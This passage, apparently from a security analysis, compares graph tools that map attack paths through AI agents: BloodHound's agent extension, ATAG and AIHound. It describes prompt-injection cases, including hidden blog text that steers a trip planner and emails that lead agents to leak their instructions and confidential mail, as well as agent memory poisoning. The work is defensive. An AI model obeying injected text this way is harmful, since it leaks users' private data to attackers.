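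Shamir discusses MCP servers as a possible influence on agents, but his list of what the extension covers doesn't include them. It also omits links between Copilot Studio agents. According to eSecurity Planet's *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors*, the feature that creates those links is on by default, and the security firm Zenity has demonstrated attacks through it.

The map could also miss permissions that agents inherit, which Compass Security found don't appear on the agent's own account. To work them out, a tool has to compare what the blueprint allows agents to inherit with what an administrator has granted to the blueprint's account in that tenant. Shamir doesn't say whether the extension does this. If it doesn't, some paths will end at an agent that seems to have very little access.

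A good argument for the cautious rule is that errors compound along a path. If a tool guessed at edges and was right 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, a path of four guessed edges would be real only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A team that kept investigating paths that didn't exist would soon stop trusting the tool, and might ignore a real path.

But a missing edge can hide a whole path, and the graph looks the same whether the path doesn't exist or the extension never collected the information. A team that finds no route from an ordinary employee to a critical system may stop looking, while an attacker could still find one by trying the workflow.

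SpecterOps could reduce this problem by displaying unconfirmed edges in a different style and leaving them out of its automatic findings. Investigators could then follow up possible paths without confusing them with confirmed ones. Since October 2026, BloodHound has similarly used dashed lines for relationships that don't count as steps in an attack, according to SpecterOps' *Release Summary*.

Even a confirmed edge describes only the moment when the tool collected the data. Somebody could make an agent public the next day, and the company's logs might not show it. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that Copilot Studio failed to record some changes to agents' sharing and login settings in August and September 2025. Microsoft fixed this by early October, but logging for two of the four kinds of event later became unreliable again and was still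 unreliable in March 2026.

Nothing public indicates that the extension's coverage has grown since July. SpecterOps' release notes up to 16 November 2026 describe additions for GitHub, Okta and Active Directory but don't mention Microsoft's agents. Its documentation from later that month doesn't list the extension among those included with the product. This is weak evidence that coverage hasn't grown, because the notes also omit the extension for Amazon's cloud, which SpecterOps announced on the same day as the Microsoft one. The company may be updating both for preview customers without publishing the details.

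### Evidence from outside SpecterOps

Nobody outside SpecterOps appears to have published a test of the extension. Help Net Security's *SpecterOps brings AWS attack path management and AI to hybrid identity security* and Lagonsin's (2026) *SpecterOps adds AWS & Entra Agent ID to BloodHound* mainly repeat the company's announcement.

The paths themselves have independent support. Maxwell-Stewart's account of makers' credentials agrees with Shamir's, though BeyondTrust sells a competing product. Datadog Security Labs and Compass Security each demonstrated what control of a blueprint allows. The extension therefore looks for real dangers, but it is unknown how many it finds in a real company or how often it draws a path that an attacker couldn't use. SpecterOps also didn't say in its announcement how common these paths are among its customers.

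### Four questions about the paths

SpecterOps and the other researchers describe possible attacks and lab tests, so the answers below apply to a hypothetical attacker who used one of these paths to copy data.

| | Taken or written? | Would a list of reachable systems have shown the loss? | Would revoking access have ended the harm? | Would an ordinary node have captured it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
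| Agent with its maker's credentials, public or not | Neither, data taken through the agent | Yes, if the list included what the agent can reach as its maker | No, copies remain | Yes, the maker's account and the resource |
| Compromised blueprint | Control of the agents' accounts taken, then data taken through them | Only if the list covered every agent under the blueprint, in every tenant | No, copies remain, though disabling the blueprint stops further use | Yes, an application's account |

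The answers support the sceptic, because BloodHound represents all of this with accounts and edges, as it does for people and ordinary applications. But the blueprint shows why a separate list for each agent isn't enough, since each list could be complete and still not show that one credential gives access to every account.

### The earlier thefts and poisonings on this map

BloodHound records more about an agent than a map that shows only what the agent can reach. The agent has an account that an attacker can take over, and the graph shows who owns the agent and who can use it. But all these edges matter because of what an attacker can reach through them, and the published description includes no node for an agent's context or persistent memory.

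The extension wouldn't have covered most of the thefts. The OpenClaw files were on one person's computer, and Drift wasn't a Microsoft agent. If Drift had used an Entra blueprint, the extension could have shown each customer which of its resources depended on Salesloft, but not that anyone had broken into Salesloft. The extension also wouldn't have found the passwords that skills and coding assistants leave in files, because it doesn't read credentials.

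BloodHound's separate GitHub extension would have been more useful for the GitHub attacks. Since September 2026 it has shown the permissions of automated jobs and the secrets they can use, which might have revealed the keys at risk in Comment and Control. The release notes don't describe an edge from a stranger's issue to the agent that reads it, so the start of the attack path would probably still be missing.

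BloodHound wouldn't have shown the poisonings, because planting a note in an agent's memory doesn't change any account, permission or connection. As with the calendar in Microsoft's scenario, BloodHound's graph could show a service that the note led the agent to misuse, but not the note.

A competing product already maps one source of an agent's context. According to BeyondTrust's *Identity Security Insights 26.05*, the product's graph traces agents on Amazon's Bedrock platform to the document collections they search, and then to the storage that holds the documents. A security team can then see who else can change those documents. Someone with that permission could feed the agent false information without being allowed to use the agent. Mapping this path requires only ordinary nodes for the agent, the collection and the storage.

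## ATAG and AIHound: graphs that include memory and stored secrets

Two other tools cover parts of what BloodHound's extension leaves out. ATAG, a research tool from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, can record that two agents exchange information through a memory they share. AIHound, an open-source scanner from the security company Netwrix, finds keys on a computer and adds them to a graph that can also represent saved conversations.

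### How MulVAL finds a path

ATAG builds on MulVAL, an attack-graph program that Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel presented in *MulVAL* (2005). MulVAL works from facts and rules. A fact describes the network, such as which user owns a file or which program has a known flaw. A rule sets out what follows when certain facts are true. One of the simplest rules covers access to files:

accessFile(P, H, Access, Path) :- execCode(P, H, Owner), filePath(H, Owner, Path)

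The conclusion is on the left and the conditions are on the right. If P can run code on machine H with the privileges of the user Owner, and Owner owns the file at Path, then P can read or change that file. Every term in brackets is a variable, so the rule applies to any attacker, machine and file.

The rule fits the MemoryTrap attack, in which a malicious package rewrote Claude Code's notes. A team would need two facts: the attacker can run code on the laptop as the developer, and the developer owns the file of notes. MulVAL would conclude that the attacker can change the notes. It can then use that conclusion as a condition in other rules, and the chain of conclusions is the attack path:

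malicious package → code running as the developer → agent's notes

Another rule from 2005 works in the opposite direction. An attacker who can change a user's files can gain that user's privileges, because the user might later run something the attacker altered. The sceptic relied on this edge in the nightly script example, and a published tool has included it for two decades.

The original MulVAL had 24 rules and could analyse a network of thousands of machines in seconds. Scanners supplied the facts about each machine, but people had to enter who owned each account and where important data was. On a real network with hundreds of users, MulVAL found a breach of the security policy, and the administrators acted on it.

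It had no rules for flaws that only leak or alter data, because the vulnerability database Ou and colleagues used didn't specify which data a flaw exposed. The gap was tolerable because 84% of the flaws in the database either raised an attacker's privileges or only made a service unavailable. The omission matters more for agents, because in the GitHub cases they leaked private data even though the attacker never ran code on anybody's computer.

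### The facts ATAG adds

Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, extended MulVAL to applications in which several agents work together. Six kinds of fact describe the application:

- *inputAgent* marks an agent that receives the user's request.
- *outputAgent* marks an agent that delivers the final answer or action.
- *execCode* names a tool that an agent can use. (In the original MulVAL, the same name means that an attacker can run code.)
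- *hacl* records that one agent passes information directly to another.
- *dataFlow* records that agents exchange information indirectly, through something they share.
- *externalInteraction* records that an agent exchanges data with an outside service, such as a website or a mail server.

Three more kinds of fact record which attacks work on a model, which model each agent uses and which safeguards an agent lacks.

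ATAG represents memory only in the channel field of its two facts about communication. The channel can be short-term memory, long-term memory that lasts between runs, or one agent's output passed directly to the next. The published attack rules accept any value in that field, so ATAG would draw the same path if a channel changed from direct output to long-term memory. But a false note in long-term memory could keep misleading agents after the attacker had gone.

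ATAG has no facts for what a memory contains or for credentials. An attacker who copied an agent's entire memory wouldn't reach any goal on the graph. ATAG's risk score for an agent doesn't depend on the memory's contents either. It is the number of the agent's connections multiplied by the success rate of known attacks on its model. An agent with years of private notes and one connection would score lower than an agent with no notes and three connections if both ran the same model.

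### A trip planner and an email responder

Gandhi and colleagues tried ATAG on two applications built with the CrewAI framework. Every agent in them ran on GPT-4o-mini.

The trip planner has three agents that work in sequence. One picks out the destination and dates from the user's request, another researches the city online, and the last writes an itinerary. In the attack, the request includes an instruction to rely on a particular blog. Hidden text on the blog recommends a place of the attacker's choosing, and the itinerary sends the traveller there. ATAG's path has three steps:

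injected instruction in the request → research agent uses the attacker's site → false information in the itinerary

The attacker first has to get a sentence into the user's own request, and Gandhi and colleagues don't explain how. A link like the ones behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons might do it.

This path ends in bad advice, without the attacker getting into any system. A list of reachable systems would miss this loss, just as it missed the biased recommendations that Microsoft warned about. Attack-graph software from 2005 can represent such a loss once somebody writes a rule for it, which supports the sceptic's argument.

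The email responder has five agents. An orchestrator hands out the work, and the others fetch mail, sort it by category, rank it by urgency and write replies. The attacker sends two emails:

1. The first threatens the sorting agent with termination and tells it to include its standing instructions in its output. The drafting agent then sends those instructions back to the attacker in a reply.
2. The second looks like an urgent work request. It leads the drafting agent to search the mailbox for confidential messages and reply with each one's sender, subject and opening words.

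ATAG's graph shows both leaks. The first is a theft from the sorting agent itself, because the instructions belong to that agent and not to any connected service. The graph includes this theft mainly as a step toward stealing the mail.

That arrangement could mislead a defender. Under the published rules, the drafting agent can leak mail only if it can also leak instructions. A team that prevented the instruction leak would see the mail leak disappear from the graph too, but the attacker could still send the second email and hope it worked. The path also starts with an injection into the orchestrator, which takes the user's request, whereas the hostile text arrives in the mail. A filter on the user's request would therefore remove the whole path from the graph, even if it inspected no email.

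### How far the tests go

Gandhi and colleagues attacked both applications and report that ATAG captured every attack path they demonstrated. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they had already written rules for these attacks, one set for the false itinerary and another for the leaked mail. They didn't use ATAG to find an attack they hadn't thought of, or check whether it draws paths that fail in practice.

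The ATAG paper also doesn't report how often its attacks worked. Its record for the attack that leaked instructions has no success rate, so ATAG's risk formula is missing one of the numbers it multiplies. Neither application used long-term memory, so the tests don't cover memory poisoning.

Someone also has to build much of the model by hand, working out from a description which agents an application has and how they connect. Gandhi and colleagues call ATAG semi-automated. Mistakes are easy to make, and their published facts contain several. The trip planner's facts spell the names of the research and itinerary agents two ways each, and the email responder's facts omit which model the sorting agent uses. MulVAL would treat two spellings as two different agents, so the facts as printed wouldn't produce the published paths, though the files behind the graphs were presumably correct. A rule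 that finds no match adds nothing, so a team could lose a real path to a typing error without noticing.

The vulnerability list is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use ATAG today. Gandhi and colleagues compiled its 44 records, which cover 37 language model versions, from three papers and their own attacks. An attack rule works only if the list has a record for the exact model an agent uses. When a company switches to a newer model, its attack paths disappear from the graph until someone tests that model and adds the results. The missing paths would mean only that nobody had tested the model, and in the experiments on planted memories, newer models weren't reliably safer. Gandhi and colleagues planned to keep extending the list and invited other researchers to contribute.

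### What AIHound looks for

AIHound starts from the files on a computer, so nobody has to describe the agents first. It grew out of Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026), a survey of how 14 AI tools store credentials. The survey gives the example of an MCP settings file containing tokens for GitHub, Slack, a database and Microsoft's Azure DevOps.

The survey overstates one figure. It cites the security company Trend Micro's finding that 48% of 19,402 MCP servers recommend storing credentials in plain text, but later concludes that almost half of MCP servers store them that way, even though some users will have ignored the recommendation.

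Netwrix's *Introducing AIHound* lists what the scanner looks for, including OAuth tokens, API keys, long-lived tokens for automated jobs, and files that any user of the computer can read. The scanner now covers 29 AI tools, according to its package page, Netwrix's *AIHound*. It doesn't change the files it reads, and it masks secrets in its reports. It can also run continuously and raise an alert when a new credential appears.

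The results can go into the community edition of BloodHound as a graph. Netwrix's *Exporting AIHound Data to BloodHound CE* describes nine types of node:

| Node type | What it represents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AICredential | An API key, OAuth token or session credential | A Claude login token |
| AIService | A platform that a credential opens | An OpenAI account |
| MCPServer | A program that offers tools or data to agents | GitHub's MCP server |
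| ConfigFile | A settings file that contains credentials | A file with tokens for several MCP servers |
| EnvVariable | An environment variable that holds a secret | A cloud key that an agent inherits from the developer |
| AITool | An AI coding assistant | Cursor |
| NetworkEndpoint | An AI service that other computers can reach | A model server with no login |
| DataStore | Conversation history, models or training data | An assistant's saved chats |
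| CredentialStore | The operating system's own store for secrets | Apple's Keychain |

(The package page puts the number of node types at 14 but doesn't name the other five.)

Netwrix has published the names of five edges. Three of them form a chain from an assistant to whatever its add-ons can open:

AITool → *UsesMCPServer* → MCPServer → *RequiresCredential* → AICredential → *Authenticates* → AIService

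The other two, *Contains* and *ExposedIn*, appear to connect credentials with the places that hold them. Ready-made searches let a team start from one credential and see everything it leads to, or find copies of the same secret in several places. The second search helps after a theft, when the owner has to replace the stolen key everywhere it is stored.

One published search for the blast radius could understate what an infostealer exposes. It starts only from credentials that AIHound rates critical, which are plain-text secrets in files that every user of the computer can read. If only the owner can read the file, AIHound rates the secret high, and the search skips it. But an infostealer usually runs as the owner and can read both kinds of file. According to Netwrix's own survey, malware needs no special privileges to copy these credentials. A team worried about infostealers should use the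 broader search, which can start from any file or credential.

### Conversation history as a node

AIHound goes further than the other two tools towards treating an agent's contents as assets, because it includes conversation history in its graph. A thief can also use conversation history to get credentials, or credentials to get the history. Netwrix warns in its survey that someone with a stolen Claude token could read the victim's conversations. It also found that Cursor saved its conversation logs in files that any user of the computer could read, and those logs may contain tokens that people pasted into a chat.

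AIHound represents memory only as something to steal. None of its published edges runs from a data store back to the agent that reads it, so the graph wouldn't show that an attacker could change what the agent does by planting a note in the store. AIHound also has no separate node type for an agent's saved notes, which matter more than old transcripts if the agent loads the notes in every session.

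AIHound also finds only what is stored on the computer it scans. A scan of an employee's laptop would not find the tokens that Drift kept in Salesloft's cloud or the memories that Copilot keeps on Microsoft's servers.

### Where each graph puts an agent's contents

| | Credentials | Context | Persistent memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloodHound's extension | As connections, and as the accounts an agent acts as | Not included | Not included |
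| ATAG | Not included | Partly, as information that passes between agents | As a channel between agents, which the published rules treat like any other |
| AIHound | As nodes, with edges to the services they open | Only as saved conversations | Under data stores, with no type of its own |

The two BloodHound entries would be more useful together. Shamir describes which accounts an agent can act as, and AIHound could add the keys stored on the laptop of the person who made the agent. But the extension Shamir describes is for BloodHound Enterprise, while Netwrix's instructions are for the community edition. Netwrix says that AIHound's nodes appear alongside a company's existing accounts, but it doesn't describe an edge that joins a stored key to the employee who owns it. Without that edge, a search for paths from the employee's account would not find the key.

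None of the three graphs has a node for the live context. ATAG comes closest because it traces hostile text from one agent to the next, but it doesn't record what else the context holds. Leaving the context out is probably sensible for a map that a team draws once and consults for weeks, since the context changes with every step the agent takes.

### Counting the exposure of one agent

An invented example shows how much the choice of graph can change the result. A company has a coding agent whose tools reach GitHub and Slack. The agent's settings files hold tokens for those two services, a database, a ticket system and a cloud account. The agent also keeps one store of past conversations. A second agent, which handles invoices, reads the same long-term memory as the coding agent and can also use a payments service and an accounts service.

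An attacker takes over the computer on which the coding agent runs. The published node and edge types are enough to count what is exposed:

| What the team counts | How the graph represents it | Items added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services the agent's tools reach | AIHound's chain from the assistant to the service | 2 | 2 |
| Other services whose tokens are in its files | ConfigFile, AICredential and AIService nodes | 3 | 5 |
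| Its saved conversations | A DataStore node | 1 | 6 |
| The invoice agent and its two services | ATAG's *dataFlow* fact with long-term memory as the channel, and two *externalInteraction* facts | 3 | 9 |

(Netwrix describes AIService nodes as AI platforms. Its search for MCP servers ends in the same type of node, so the example uses it for ordinary services as well.)

A reach-only map built from the agent's tools would show only two of the nine items. Searching the disk would add three more, which requires no new idea about agents because the extra tokens are ordinary secrets in ordinary files. The conversations add a sixth item, which opens no service. The last three come from the shared memory, and the team would have to work them out by hand because AIHound has no edge for shared memory and ATAG doesn't search for tokens. The memory itself isn't among the nine because ATAG treats it as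 a channel, but a team that counted it as an asset would get ten.

Suppose the company discovers the break-in and revokes all five of the coding agent's tokens. The attacker loses those five services, but four items remain exposed: the conversations, the invoice agent and its two services. If the company had worked from the shorter list, it would have revoked only the tokens for GitHub and Slack, leaving seven items exposed, including a database and a cloud account that still accepted the stolen tokens.

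To deal with the four, the company also has to clean the shared memory or stop the invoice agent from reading it. Either step removes the route to the invoice agent and its services. If the attacker has already copied the conversations, they stay exposed whatever the company does.

The nine items aren't equally exposed. The attacker can use a working token or read a saved conversation immediately. To affect the invoice agent, the attacker has to plant a note, and planted notes often failed in the earlier experiments. Even a successful note gives the attacker only some influence over the invoice agent's work and no access to its tokens, and the payment service might still refuse an unusual request. The memory path therefore adds at most three items.

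The damage could extend beyond the nine items. If an employee once pasted a password into a conversation with the coding agent, the sixth item leads to another service that isn't on the graph.
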